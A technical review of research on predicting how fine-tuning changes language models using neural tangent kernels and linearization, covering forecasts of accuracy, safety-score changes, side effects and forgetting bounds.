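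This explanation fits the theorem but not all the results. Before fine-tuning, the model was already much better than chance on SNLI and on MNLI, a similar task, yet the kernel did poorly on both. On two other sentence-pair tasks, QNLI and RTE, the model started near chance and the kernel could often match fine-tuning. If the kernel's performance depended only on how close the model started to a solution, these results should have been reversed. Malladi and colleagues acknowledge that they can't explain this.

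### How demanding the tests were

Malladi and colleagues set the thresholds behind these counts by hand, and they urge readers to look at the underlying numbers. The kernel "solves" a task if it achieves at least 90% of the fine-tuned model's performance, which includes whatever the model could do before training. On CR, a task of classifying customer reviews, the pretrained model already scored 86.2%, and SGD with 16 examples per class raised this to 93.3%. The pretrained model thus had 92% of the final performance, so a forecast that fine-tuning would change nothing would have met the threshold.

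The linearization test evaluates the linear expansion at the fine-tuned weights and measures its accuracy. A run passes if this linear model recovers at least half of the accuracy gained in fine-tuning. On SST-5, which sorts film reviews into five grades, fine-tuning with Adam on 64 examples per class raised average accuracy from 32.6% to 48.5%. The linear model reached 42.9%, or 65% of the gain, so it passed despite missing more than a third of the improvement. Its error could be larger than this suggests, because an output can be far from its true value without changing which label ranks first.

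The linear model can also do worse than the pretrained one. On SNLI with 16 examples per class, Adam reached 64.6% on average, but the linear expansion at the same final weights reached 47.2%, below the 49.8% before training. With 64 examples, the expansion reached 56.9%, against 76.9% for the real network. The two sign-based kernels, which were fitted separately to the same data, reached 64.1% and 66.8%. Kernel regression was more accurate than the linear expansion at the actual final weights. Its accuracy shows that the pretrained features are useful for the task, but it doesn't show that fine-tuning used them in the same way.

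The difference between matching accuracy and passing the linearization test is even clearer on AG News. With 16 examples per class, the sign-based kernels scored 82.3% and 83.6%, and Adam scored 84.0%. Yet every Adam run failed the linearization test, while most SGD runs on the same data passed. The likely cause is the learning rate, which Malladi and colleagues chose for validation accuracy. Whether a kernel describes fine-tuning therefore depends on the training settings as well as the model and data, and developers usually tune those settings for performance rather than predictability.

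A finer test is whether the kernel can predict the value of individual training examples. *Helpful or Harmful Data?* tested this with Shapley values, which average how much an example improves test accuracy when added to training subsets of different sizes. The paper computed these values for 50 examples from a training set of 500, once by repeatedly fine-tuning BERT with Adam and once by kernel regression. The Pearson correlation between the two was 0.57 and 0.70 on two film-review tasks, 0.78 on RTE and 0.84 on MRPC. A competing approximation that trained for only one epoch had correlations between 0.28 and 0.68. The kernel was clearly better, but at a correlation of 0.57, a linear fit to its values explains only about a third of the variance in the values from fine-tuning. One of the two lowest correlations was on SST-2, where the kernel and fine-tuning had almost identical accuracy in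 the RoBERTa experiments.

### Keeping the network close to linear

Another approach is to change fine-tuning so that the linear forecast works better. With a penalty of strength λ on the squared distance from the pretrained weights, Rahimi Afzal and colleagues' bound on the gap between the network and its separately trained linear copy at time t is:

gap ≤ 2L²D · (4HD/λ + 1) · (t − (1 − e^(−λt))/λ)

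D is the starting distance from the targets, L limits the size of the output gradient, and H limits how fast that gradient changes as the weights move. With a fixed penalty, the bound eventually grows in proportion to training time, t. As the penalty shrinks to zero, the bound approaches 4L²HD²t². A very strong penalty doesn't make the bound vanish, because in the proof the linear copy trains without the penalty and keeps learning while the penalty keeps the network almost unchanged.

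Their experiments used LoRA on RoBERTa-base with a version of the penalty that switches off when it would slow the fall in the loss. On CoLA, a test of whether sentences are grammatical, the strongest penalty cut the distance moved from 0.96 to 0.28. It also cut the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the network's predictions and those of the linear model from 0.21 to 0.11, but lowered accuracy from 79.7% to 74.6%. Moderate penalties kept accuracy near 80% but reduced the divergence less.

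On SST-2, the divergence was 0.54 with no penalty and 0.32 with the strongest penalty. For scale, a model that is 95% sure of one of two labels has a divergence of about 0.49 from an even split, using natural logarithms. Staying closer to the pretrained weights brought the two models' predictions closer together but did not make them interchangeable. *Explaining and Predicting Fine-Tuning in Large Models via Linearization*, which summarizes the same line of work, notes that a linear approximation does not always capture ordinary fine-tuning well.

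Rahimi Afzal and colleagues also make a cruder forecast from the starting kernel's condition number, roughly the ratio of its largest to its smallest eigenvalue, which they compute from only 32 training examples. On the Yelp review dataset, this took 245 seconds, while fine-tuning took 46,096 seconds. Datasets with lower condition numbers tended to have higher final accuracy, but the condition number was much less informative within a dataset. On Yelp, changing which weights to train varied it from 39 to 4,167, but accuracy stayed between 88.20% and 88.24%. The condition number may therefore help predict which datasets are easy, but not help choose a training method.

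Instead of penalizing distance, one can replace the network with its linear expansion. This has been useful in task arithmetic, which treats the weight change from fine-tuning as a vector that one can add to a model to teach it a task or subtract to remove the task. Vectors for different tasks often interfere. Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues (2023) found less interference in tangent space, where the linear expansion replaces the network during both training and use, and *Dataless Weight Disentanglement in Task Arithmetic via Kronecker-Factored Approximate Curvature* (Porrello, Buzzega and colleagues, 2026) builds on their experiments. The linearization error in tangent space is zero by construction, so the reduced interference isn't evidence that ordinary fine-tuning is linear, though it is a reason to use linear models.

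The linear setting also gives an exact formula for side effects on other tasks. If training on one task changes the weights by τ, the output on an input x from another task changes by ∇f(x; w₀) · τ. Averaging the square of this change over the other task's inputs gives τᵀGτ, where G is a matrix built from those inputs' features at the pretrained weights. Porrello and colleagues penalize an approximation of this quantity during training, which lets a developer limit the side effect without having the other task's data. In an ordinary network, the formula is only a first-order estimate.

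### Generative models and longer training

Most direct comparisons between kernels and fine-tuning use small models and classification tasks, but later work on generative models still relies on them. *LARK* (2026), a method for choosing reasoning examples to train on, assumes a nearly constant kernel and cites Malladi and colleagues as empirical support. *Curvature-Guided LoRA* (2026) also cites earlier tests to justify a linear approximation for pretrained language models. But in their 2023 experiments, Malladi and colleagues used a model with 125 million parameters and at most 512 examples per class, and they list the restriction to one model and few-shot classification among their limitations.

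Wang and colleagues found that the kernel of 8-billion-parameter models keeps almost the same direction during instruction tuning, which makes the assumption more plausible. They also used the starting kernel to select training data. From a general collection of 1.8 million examples, they chose 9,000 that had high average kernel entries with 1,000 examples from a specialist field such as medicine or law. Training Llama3-8B-Instruct on the combined data improved its average score by 8.7 points, compared with 0.8 for the specialist data alone. Randomly chosen general examples also helped, so only part of the gain comes from selecting with the kernel. The selection score can rank examples by how strongly they interact with the specialist data, but it leaves out the loss derivatives, so it doesn't predict how much any output will change.

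Reinforcement learning may keep models closer to their linear expansion. In *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training*, Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) studied training in which a language model attempts problems and is rewarded when a program confirms its answer. They put the final weights into the linear expansion, as in the linearization test above, but compared whole probability distributions instead of accuracy. The expansion often approximated the trained models well, and the features changed very little.

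Even when the linearization error is small, a forecaster still has to predict the final weights. This is harder in reinforcement learning, where the training data isn't known in advance because it comes from attempts the model generates as it learns. Nguyen and colleagues also argue that long training on hard problems can gradually take a model out of the lazy regime. If so, a good linear fit after an ordinary run would not imply a good fit after a much longer one.

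### Side effects need a separate test

Accuracy depends only on which answer has the highest score. On SST-2 with 16 examples per class, the fine-tuned model was wrong on 11.0% of test reviews and the kernel on 11.7%. The two models could have disagreed on fewer than 1% of the reviews or on nearly 23%, depending on how much their mistakes overlapped.

Accuracy also ignores the size of a change once the label is right, but side effects depend on it. Suppose the features never move and the kernel ratio K(B, A)/K(A, A) between an unrelated prompt B and a training example A is −0.5, so the margin on B falls by half of any rise on A. A forecaster expects training to raise the margin on A by 4, but it rises by 8. Either increase is enough to get A right, so the forecast looks perfect on the trained task. On B, the margin in favour of a safe answer starts at 3. The forecast fall of 2 would leave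 the answer safe, but the real fall of 4 makes it unsafe.

Such mismatches arise easily because the standard logarithmic loss has no finite target, so margins can keep growing after every label is right. The kernel regressions of Malladi and colleagues don't determine the size of the change either. The researchers tried target scales from 10 to 10,000 and kept the one with the best validation performance. Once the targets are much larger than the pretrained outputs, doubling them in a squared-error regression barely affects the predicted labels but roughly doubles the predicted change on every other prompt. Validation on the trained task therefore can't determine which scale is right for those prompts.

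Malladi and colleagues define kernel behaviour for an arbitrary input, including prompts unrelated to the fine-tuning task, but they measured linearization and feature change on test examples from that task. A good prompt can keep the loss derivatives small by making the task similar to pretraining, but it does not ensure that the features of unrelated inputs stay fixed in a model of ordinary width.

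In a small image-classification experiment, Nguyen and colleagues pretrained a network on data in which some classes were much more common than others, then used reinforcement learning to improve it on the rare ones. Performance over repeated attempts rose at first and later declined, while the loss on the common classes increased steadily. They suggest that language models similarly forget easy problems when their representations move far from the original ones. If they are right, this forgetting gets worse under the same conditions that make the kernel computed at the pretrained weights unreliable.

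## How far from the pretrained weights do Taylor predictions hold?

Taylor predictions are nearly exact for a single small training step, and they can rank the effects of somewhat larger updates well. Researchers report errors of 1% to 5% for complete runs, but these are percentages of the total loss or accuracy, which can be much larger than the change from training. How far a prediction holds also depends on which direction the weights move.

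### Single steps

Predictions are most accurate for a single step from the checkpoint where the gradients were computed. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025, revised 2026), in *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning*, tested such predictions for direct preference optimization (DPO) and proximal policy optimization (PPO). DPO trains on pairs of responses, raising the probability of the preferred one relative to the rejected one. PPO is a reinforcement-learning method that rewards responses the model generates itself. At each checkpoint, the researchers predicted the fall in loss on a set of target responses from the inner product of that loss's gradient and the training objective's gradient. They then applied one gradient step to a copy of the model and measured the actual fall. The squared correlation between predicted and actual falls was close to 1 across checkpoints,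 both for DPO on Qwen3-1.7B and for PPO on Pythia-2.8B.

This test was easier than forecasting a training run because the researchers recomputed both gradients at every checkpoint and used the same batch for the prediction and the step. They left the learning rate out of the prediction, so the correlation shows that predictions were proportional to the real changes, not that they were the right size. They also defined the step as a plain gradient step, although the training runs used a version of Adam.

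Accurate one-step predictions can still be misleading about a whole run. The researchers split each DPO update into a part that raises preferred responses and a part that lowers rejected ones. The inner product showed whether an update moved the model toward its eventual behaviour, because the target responses were those the model gave at the end of training. On prompts from outside the training dataset, raising preferred responses at first moved Pythia-2.8B toward its eventual behaviour, and lowering rejected ones moved it away. Both effects persisted at step 3,000 but had reversed by step 6,000. Extending the initial one-step predictions over the whole run would therefore have given both effects the wrong sign in the later part. In PPO, the two parts opposed each other at every checkpoint and largely cancelled, so a modest error in either one could change the sign of the total.

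In the Qwen3-4B test in *Dynamics Reveals Structure*, predictions got worse as a single step got longer. At a step size of 0.001, the regression slope of actual on predicted logit changes was 0.99. At 0.01 it was 0.89, meaning predictions were about 12% too large, but they still explained 98% of the variance, so their ranking was almost perfect. At 0.1 the slope fell to 0.21 and the predictions explained only 19% of the variance.

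Side effects depend on how much the gradients of different outputs overlap. In the same paper, the gradients for a factual statement and its negation in Qwen3-4B had a worryingly high average cosine similarity of 0.85, using the weights of the last block and the output layer. The first-order forecast is therefore that training the model to answer "Paris" after "The capital of France is" also makes "Paris" more likely after "The capital of France is not".

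### Larger updates to a safety score

Qi, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ASCENT*, tested predictions of how safely a model responds to harmful prompts. Their method interrupts ordinary fine-tuning at intervals to push the weights in a direction that should make these responses safer. They find this direction by estimating the gradient of a safety score from 50 harmful prompts. The score comes from Llama Guard 3, which classifies responses as safe or unsafe. Each push moves every selected weight matrix by a distance of 0.02.

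To check the first-order prediction, they moved the weights by 0.25 to 2 times this distance at checkpoints during the fine-tuning of Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-30B on four tasks. They then measured the change in safety on 100 other harmful prompts, with GPT-4o as a second judge.

| Distance per matrix | Correlation, Llama Guard | Sign agreement, Llama Guard | Correlation, GPT-4o | Sign agreement, GPT-4o |
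|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 0.96 | 97.4% | 0.90 | 94.1% |
| 0.01 | 0.95 | 96.2% | 0.88 | 92.8% |
| 0.02 | 0.92 | 94.3% | 0.84 | 90.6% |
| 0.04 | 0.77 | 85.7% | 0.68 | 80.9% |

The pattern fits the error bound that Qi and colleagues derive. If the estimated gradient is off by at most ε and the gradient changes by at most L per unit of distance, the error at distance ρ is at most

ρε + Lρ²/2

The predicted change grows in proportion to ρ, the distance from the pretrained weights. Doubling ρ therefore doubles the relative error from curvature but doesn't change the relative error from a poor gradient estimate.

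These results are good evidence that a gradient can predict changes in safety over a useful distance. But the researchers built every test direction from the 32 leading components of the safety gradient in each matrix and tested it both forwards and backwards. This produces clear positive and negative effects, which are easier to predict. An update from ordinary task training may overlap only slightly with the safety gradient, so curvature could account for more of its effect. The researchers also don't report the average size of the prediction errors.

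The safety gradient changes during fine-tuning. One study compared its leading components at one checkpoint with the same components some steps later. The longest interval at which the cosine similarity stayed above 0.8 in all 16 combinations of model and task was 16 steps. The runs lasted 80 steps at a low learning rate, so a safety forecast made only from the starting gradient would be partly out of date well before the end.

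### Forecasts of complete runs

The strongest case for accuracy over a whole run comes from methods for choosing training data. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Fine-tuning from Multiple Data Sources*, wanted to know which auxiliary tasks would help a model learn a target task. Simple gradient comparisons were little help. On 38 instruction-following tasks with TinyLlama-1.1B, the cosine similarity between two tasks' average gradients had a correlation below 0.2 with the loss after training on both. Their algorithm, GradEx, instead estimates where training would end:

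1. Fine-tune the model on all the tasks together to get joint weights w*.
2. Compute the output and gradient for every training example at w*, and randomly project each gradient down to 100 numbers.
3. For each subset of tasks, treat the network as linear around w* and find the weights that minimize the linear model's loss on that subset.
4. Put these estimated weights into the network and measure its loss on the target task's validation data.

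For a yes-or-no task with labels y of +1 or −1, step 3 minimizes the average of

log(1 + exp(−y · [f(x; w*) + ∇f(x; w*) · (w − w*)]))

over the examples in the subset. This is a logistic regression with gradients as its inputs, and solving it takes less than two seconds. Unlike the one-step gradient product, it lets the loss derivatives shrink as the linear model fits its data.

GradEx doesn't use the final weights of any individual subset run. But it starts from a model already trained on all the candidate data and estimates how the result would differ if the developer left some of that data out. This is easier than forecasting from the pretrained weights.

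*Efficient Ensemble for Fine-tuning Language Models on Multiple Datasets* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) removed this advantage. The successor method, EnsembleLoRA, computes gradients at the pretrained model with a newly initialized LoRA adapter and then solves the same kind of regression. It uses the estimates to group datasets that train well together, then trains an adapter for each group. LoRA's standard initialization sets one of the two low-rank matrices to zero. The linear model can then account only for changes in that matrix, because changes in the other have no first-order effect, for the same reason that the forecast for h was zero in the two-weight network.

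The 2026 kernel surrogate study by Zhang and colleagues uses such estimates to train another predictor. It samples many subsets of tasks, estimates the result for each from the linear expansion, and fits a kernel regression that predicts the result from the list of included tasks. The regression's kernel, which is not the eNTK, treats two subsets as similar if they differ in few tasks, so the predictor can represent interactions that a sum of task scores would miss. The method also uses the linear expansion to predict test outputs, whereas GradEx and EnsembleLoRA use it only to estimate the weights.

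| Method | Expands around | Final weights | Predicts | Accuracy against real results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GradEx | Weights after joint training on all tasks | Estimated by regression | Average loss on a target task | Squared relative error of 0.0002 to 0.009 |
| EnsembleLoRA | Pretrained weights with a new adapter | Estimated by regression | Test accuracy on each dataset | Relative error of 4.2% to 4.8%, correlation up to 0.6 |
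| Kernel surrogate | Starting weights | Estimated by regression | Average test loss or reward | Rank correlation of 0.30 to 0.80 |

All three predict averages over a dataset. An average can be accurate despite large errors on single prompts if those errors cancel.

### What a 1% error means

The 1% figure for GradEx is a squared relative error, so its square root is a better measure of the typical error. For Llama-3-8B on the instruction-following tasks, a squared error of 0.00027 corresponds to an error of about 1.6% of the loss. The largest squared error, 0.0089 for GPT-2 on a question-answering dataset, corresponds to about 9.4%.

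Even 1.6% may not be small compared with the differences the method is meant to predict. In one of the two tests, each subset contained 75% of the tasks, so any two subsets shared at least half of the tasks. If the subsets' losses typically differed from the average by 2%, for example, always predicting the average loss would give a squared relative error of about 0.0004, close to many of GradEx's results.

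EnsembleLoRA's estimates of test accuracy were within 5% of the real values on average over 50 random combinations of three datasets, but their correlation with the real accuracies was at most 0.6. A linear fit to the estimates would therefore explain at most 36% of the variance in real accuracy.

The estimates are still useful for choosing data, because finding a good subset doesn't require the exact loss for every subset. In instruction tuning, selecting tasks with GradEx gave results within 1% of those from actually training on each subset, and used less than 0.5% of the computing power. It also did better than three established selection methods that used similar amounts of computing power.

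In the kernel surrogate study, linearization errors were similarly small but predictive accuracy was modest. In modular arithmetic, the relative linearization error averaged 2.4%, but the predictions' rank correlations with real outcomes were 0.30 for addition and 0.52 for a quadratic formula. On robot-control tasks, the correlation was 0.80. Training noise and errors in the subset predictor also affect these scores, so linearization alone may not explain the low ones. The study's other two correlations, 0.37 and 0.54, come from changing the examples in a prompt, which leaves the model's weights unchanged, so they are not evidence about fine-tuning.

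### Why distance alone is not enough

Li and colleagues also measured linearization error by putting real fine-tuned weights into the expansion around w*. They tested 12 language models at distances between 0.05% and 0.25% of the overall size of the weights. For Llama-3-8B, the typical error rose from about 0.5% of the output at the shortest distance to 2.2% at the longest. For OPT-1.3B, it rose from about 1% at a distance of 0.20% to 7% at 0.25%. If the error grew with the square of the distance, it would have reached only about 1.6%, so it isn't safe to extrapolate the good results at short distances to longer ones.

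In EnsembleLoRA, fine-tuning moved the weights of Llama-3 models by 0.12% to 0.16% of the size of the pretrained weights. At the weights these runs reached, the linearization error for LoRA was below 1%, and tests on models with up to 34 billion parameters gave similar results. With the pretrained weights compressed to 4 bits each, the error was below 3%.

A movement of 0.2%, as some models in the GradEx tests showed, can be much longer than the step of 0.1 at which the Qwen3-4B test failed. If 4 billion weights have a typical size of 0.02, the weight vector has a length of about 1,300. A step of 0.1 is less than 0.01% of that length, or about one twenty-fifth of the 0.2% movement. The Qwen3-4B step changed only one layer, in the direction that changes one logit fastest. An ordinary fine-tuning update spreads over many layers, and much of it may hardly affect a given output.

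The two tests also measure error differently. The Qwen3-4B test compares predicted and actual changes, while the GradEx test divides the error by the whole output. A forecaster therefore can't assume that a distance that is safe in one setting is also safe in another.

### Forgetting and curvature

The average loss on the pretraining data is a special case, because long pretraining leaves its gradient close to zero. A first-order expansion of this loss predicts almost no forgetting for any small update. Watts, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting*, therefore use the second-order term:

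rise in pretraining loss ≈ ½ ΔᵀHΔ

Here Δ is the change in the weights, and H is the matrix of second derivatives of the pretraining loss. The term equals half the squared length of Δ times the curvature in the direction of Δ.

A first-order forecast of the network's outputs can capture part of this curvature. Suppose it predicts that an update raises the margin on some examples and lowers it by the same amount on others. Because the logarithmic loss is convex in the margin, the loss can rise more on the second group than it falls on the first, so the average loss can rise even though its gradient is zero. The rest of H comes from changes in the features, which a first-order forecast ignores. Individual facts also differ from the average because their own gradients need not be close to zero.

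Watts and colleagues tested the quadratic prediction on models with 60 million parameters. They pretrained the models on 12 to 192 billion tokens, fine-tuned them on computer code at a range of learning rates, and put the actual weight change from each run into the formula. The prediction usually overestimated the pretraining loss after fine-tuning. It was close at low learning rates, but its error grew with the learning rate and with the length of pretraining.

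The formula used the exact final weights, not a guess about where training would end, so these errors come from the shape of the loss beyond the region where a quadratic describes it well. The prediction was usually too high, so it could serve as a rough upper limit on forgetting. But this pattern is empirical and not guaranteed to hold, and the limit applies only to the average loss.

The quadratic prediction was also more accurate for models pretrained with sharpness-aware minimization (SAM) than for standard ones. SAM first shifts the weights in a direction that raises the loss, then uses the gradient from that point to update the original weights. This favours weights around which the loss rises slowly. When two models pretrained on 192 billion tokens were fine-tuned on code to the same loss, the pretraining loss rose by about 0.1 for the SAM model and 0.5 for the standard one. Watts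 and colleagues attribute the reduced forgetting to lower curvature in the direction of fine-tuning, not to a smaller change in the weights.

Flatter starting points helped the data-selection methods too. When Li and colleagues used a sharpness-aware method for GradEx's joint training, the estimation error fell by 23%. When Zhang and colleagues trained a small transformer on modular arithmetic with ordinary SGD, curvature kept rising and the LDS of a linear predictor eventually fell to 0.01. With SAM, both stayed fairly steady. Two models with the same number of parameters can therefore differ a lot in how far a forecast holds, depending on their earlier training.

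### From one step to a whole run

Ren splits the effect of one training step into three factors, and a 2025 paper with Danica Sutherland, *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, applies the same approach to language models. For a training example A and another input B, the decomposition is:

change in log-probabilities on B ≈ −η · N(B) · K(B, A) · G(A)

G(A) is the gap between the model's predicted probabilities and the target on A. K(B, A) is the eNTK, which is now a matrix because each input has several possible answers. It converts the gap on A into a change in the logits on B. N(B) is a normalization factor that converts changes in logits into changes in log-probabilities.

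Normalization causes an error in forecasts of log-probability because probabilities must add up to one. Suppose the model gives an answer to B a probability of 0.7, and a training step raises that answer's logit by 1 without changing the others. The first-order forecast predicts that its log-probability will rise by 1 − 0.7 = 0.3. The actual rise is 0.21, because the answer's probability increases during the step and has less room left to grow. This error would occur even if the logits were linear in the weights. A forecast of the margin between two answers avoids it, because normalization changes both log-probabilities by the same amount and cancels out.

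Over a run, G shrinks as the model fits its data, and N changes as the predictions on B change. The evidence that K is more stable is Ren's experiment with handwritten digits, which tracked the overall size of the kernel matrix between pairs of digits. The relative sizes stayed stable, which supports using the kernel to predict which inputs will interact most strongly. But overall size doesn't show which answers a step makes more likely, so the experiment doesn't establish that the direction of each effect is stable. It also doesn't test the kernels of large language models.

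Rankings can stay stable while magnitudes change, because all the kernel entries can grow together. If they triple early in training, each step with a given loss derivative changes every output three times as much. A safety margin that was forecast to fall from 3 to 2 could then fall to zero.

With several training examples, the ranking of total effects can change during training even if the features and the kernel stay fixed. Suppose prompt P has a kernel entry of 10 with an easy example and zero with a hard one, while prompt Q has zero with the easy example and 5 with the hard one. If both examples start with the same loss derivative, the first step changes P twice as much as Q. But the model soon fits the easy example, and its loss derivative falls to nearly zero. If the learning rate times the loss derivative adds up to 0.05 for the easy example and 0.2 for the hard one over the run,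 P changes by 0.5 and Q by 1, so the one-step forecast ranks the two side effects in the wrong order.

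## Can measurements at the start of a run predict what will be forgotten?

Measurements made before a fine-tuning run can identify some facts that a language model will almost certainly keep, but they are much worse at identifying the facts it will lose. Records of what the model forgot in earlier runs have often predicted these losses better than gradients have.

### Probing a reference run

In *When Can First-Order Models of Fine-Tuning Bound Forgetting?*, Jianchang Su and Wei Zhang wanted an upper limit, known in advance, on the probability that fine-tuning makes a model forget each individual fact. Their experiments use two rounds of LoRA fine-tuning. Task A teaches a model 320 invented facts, each linking a made-up name to one of four answers. Su and Zhang protect 64 of these facts and test them with wording that did not appear in training. Task B then teaches 128 new facts of the same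 kind, usually over 40 steps of SGD. In a second version, the protected facts are 64 true statements that the pretrained model already gets right, and task B trains the model on 256 false statements about other subjects.

Each protected fact is checked every ten steps. It counts as forgotten if its margin over the strongest of the other three answers is negative at any check.

The method starts with a reference run of task B, using a fixed order of training batches. It then uses eight directions in weight space, derived from the margin gradients of 16 protected facts. Each probe moves the weights by 0.02 forwards or backwards along one direction and replays part of the reference run with the same batches. If a fact's margin ends at 0.71 after the forward move and 0.69 after the backward one, its response coefficient for that direction is 0.02/0.04 = 0.5. Together, the probes give a linear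 model of how any small combination of the eight moves would change each margin.

The correlations of 0.974 to 0.998 come from random combinations of the same eight directions. The predicted changes were also about the right size, with regression slopes between 0.90 and 1.08. When Su and Zhang used random directions instead of gradient-based ones, the correlation was 0.057, because the margin changes were smaller than the model's numerical noise.

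This linear model has two advantages over a forecast that uses only the starting gradients. The reference run already shows how training on this data affects each fact, so the model only has to predict how a different batch order would change the result. The probes also pass through real training steps, so their measured effects include any feature changes during those steps.

### Five forecasts that failed

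For each of the five failed predictions, Su and Zhang had set the criterion for success in advance.

| Prediction | Result on new data |
|---|---|
| Each fact's probability of being forgotten, to within 0.05 on average | Average error of 0.060, all from false alarms |
| Changing the direction of noise added to training shifts the forgetting rate by 0.145 | Shift of 0.032 (95% interval −0.043 to 0.105) |
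| Drift in the response coefficients ranks facts by prediction error | Rank correlation fell from 0.639 to 0.075 |
| Two training histories that reach the same margins have the same distribution of outcomes | Rejected (p = 0.00035) |
| Two gradient-based directions predict how runs diverge from matched states | Predicted the amount (rank correlation 0.658) but not the direction |

The first prediction missed its target only narrowly, while the third had almost no value on new facts. The fourth result matters most for forecasting because it means a model's current margins aren't enough to determine what it will forget next.

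Much of the problem is that fine-tuning moves the weights farther than the distances at which the linear model was tested. In Qwen3-0.6B, Su and Zhang checked the model for weight changes of up to 0.080 along the eight directions, and at that distance its relative error was already 0.37. The median margin was 0.71 and the median response was 0.50 per unit of distance, so forgetting a typical fact would take a change of about 1.4, which is about 18 times the largest change they checked. Random variation between batches alone moves the weights by about 0.77 over 40 steps, so every run leaves the tested region whether or not the model forgets anything.

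A coupling argument shows why this matters. Imagine the real training process and the local model running side by side and taking identical steps whenever possible. They can separate in only two ways: the local model gets a step wrong, or the real run leaves the region where the local model was tested. For any event, such as forgetting a particular fact, this gives

|real probability − predicted probability| ≤ P(the run leaves the tested region) + Σₜ εₜ

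where εₜ limits the difference between the two processes' probabilities for step t inside the region. If εₜ is 0.001 for each of 40 steps and a run has a 10% chance of leaving, the prediction is off by at most 0.14. If every run leaves, the limit is at least 1, so it rules nothing out.

More detailed measurements at the start can't fix this. Su and Zhang prove that two systems can match exactly inside the tested region, including all derivatives up to any chosen order, and still give very different probabilities for what happens after a run leaves that region. This is a worst case. Real networks may behave more regularly, but a guarantee would need a further assumption about them.

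### From a forecast to a bound

Su and Zhang therefore asked the narrower question of how likely a margin is to fall to 0.01, a boundary they set just above zero. In the linear model, the margin in a new run equals the reference margin plus a sum of random effects, one for each step. Each effect comes from the difference between that step's batch gradient and its expected value. This sum is a martingale, meaning that its next term averages zero whatever came before.

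Freedman's inequality limits how far a martingale is likely to stray. As *Freedman's inequality for matrix martingales* (2011) explains, the limit depends on the variance that builds up over the steps and on the largest possible single step. For a protected fact, the resulting bound is

P(margin falls below the boundary) ≤ exp(−(a − R)² / (2[V + c(a − R)/3]))

Here a is the smallest distance between the reference margin and the boundary, V is twice the variance estimated from the probes, and c is the largest effect one step can have. Training limits c by shortening any gradient longer than a fixed length. The random sum uses response coefficients measured at the end of the run, and R limits the error from using them at earlier checks, when the coefficients were different. The bound applies only if R is less than a.

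Suppose a = 0.5, V = 0.01 and c = 0.02. If the coefficients don't change, R is zero and the bound is about 0.00008. The bound rises to about 0.024 at R = 0.2 and 0.17 at R = 0.3. At R = 0.6 there is no guarantee, because the change in coefficients alone could move the margin past the boundary.

A large R can be a sign that features are changing, but it can also have other causes. Even in a network with fixed features, later training steps can partly undo a change to the weights, so the effect of that change on a margin varies over time.

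The mathematical guarantee covers only the linear model. It would extend to the real network only if the two stayed close throughout training, which Su and Zhang did not establish. They instead tested the bounds on new runs, usually 32 for each combination of model, facts, learning rate and random seed.

### How well the bounds held

There were 112 such combinations, or conditions. Su and Zhang considered only facts whose margins stayed positive throughout the reference run, and counted a fact as guaranteed if its bound was below 0.05. They compared the complete bound with a version that sets R to zero, and with a more cautious bound, based on the Azuma inequality, that replaces the variance estimate with a worst case. A condition counted as failed if the model forgot at least one guaranteed fact significantly more often than that fact's bound allowed.

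| Bound | Facts guaranteed | Conditions with a failure | Guaranteed facts forgotten, over all test runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simplified (R = 0) | 81.0% | 14 of 112 | 344 of 118,928 |
| Complete | 23.8% | 0 of 112 | 0 of 34,256 |
| Azuma (R = 0) | 17.3% | 0 of 112 | 0 of 24,688 |

The simplified bound failed on 34 facts, all with R at least as large as a. Su and Zhang also tried a version that used the right coefficients at each check and so didn't need R. It still failed in five conditions, again only on facts with R at least as large as a, so ignoring R was not the only problem. On the facts where the simplified bound failed, the final margins typically varied 14.6 times as much between runs as the linear model predicted. Even on facts with R below a, they typically varied 1.6 times as much as predicted. The complete bound held anyway because almost all the facts it covered were far from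 the boundary.

The risk of forgetting rose with the ratio R/a. The model forgot none of the 1,436 facts with a ratio below 1, but it forgot 63.1% of those with a ratio of 16 or more in at least one run. Most facts with R above a still survived every test run, which is why the complete bound covers so few.

Su and Zhang noticed the link between failures and R only after seeing some of the outcomes. They then ran two confirmatory studies covering 43 new conditions. The complete bound held in all of them. The simplified bound failed on three facts, all with R at least as large as a, which fits the pattern, but three facts are too few to confirm it. The test for failure is also weak in a single condition, because with 32 runs, a fact with a bound of 0.05 counts as a failure only if the model forgets it in at least eight. The pooled result is stronger evidence, since the complete bounds would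 have allowed about 131 cases of forgetting and there were none.

A much simpler rule did nearly as well. It doesn't use the probes and accepts any fact that stays at least 0.66 above the boundary in the reference run. Su and Zhang chose this threshold using earlier conditions, and the rule had no failures in 71 later conditions. It covered 12% of facts in those later conditions, compared with 19% for the complete bound.

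The probes also take a lot of computation because each one replays part of the reference run. For 40 training steps, they took as much computation as a median of 38 test runs, and for 80 steps, as much as 68. A developer could instead run the fine-tuning 59 times, which at 80 steps takes less computation than the probes. If a fact survived every run, the developer could be 95% confident that its risk of being forgotten was below 5%, because 0.95⁵⁹ is about 0.048.

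For a single planned run, training the model and checking the facts afterwards takes even less compute. Su and Zhang suggest the bounds are useful when developers apply the same update many times from one starting point, for example when adapting a shared model for many users. The results don't apply to other starting points. At one setting, the number of times Qwen3-0.6B forgot a fact ranged from 0 to 233 across seeds.

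All of these results are for LoRA with SGD. They have not been tested with full fine-tuning or Adam. Under Adam, the response to the probes stopped being linear after about ten steps.

### Which examples does a correction damage?

Other researchers have tried to rank examples by their risk of being forgotten, which is easier than guaranteeing that any one of them is safe. *What Will My Model Forget?* (Jin and Ren, 2024) studies what happens when a developer fine-tunes a language model on one question that it got wrong. For example, correcting FLAN-T5 on a question about public relations made it wrongly judge that two questions about losing weight were not duplicates.

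On the public relations question, the correction lowered the logits of "not" and "duplicates" by 3.38 and 3.78, which did not affect the answer because neither word was a likely choice. About a tenth of this change carried over to the weight-loss example, where "duplicates" had led "not" by only 0.07. There, "duplicates" fell by 0.40 and "not" by 0.26, so the answer changed from "duplicates" to "not".

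The kernel formula predicts this kind of transfer by multiplying the change on the corrected example A by K(B, A)/K(A, A). For models with many possible output words, computing the full kernel was too expensive, so Jin and Ren used the kernel for the output layer alone. They compared it with three other methods:

- A frequency baseline predicts that the model will forget an example if earlier corrections often made it do so.
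- A trained version of the kernel method learns how strongly changes transfer between examples.
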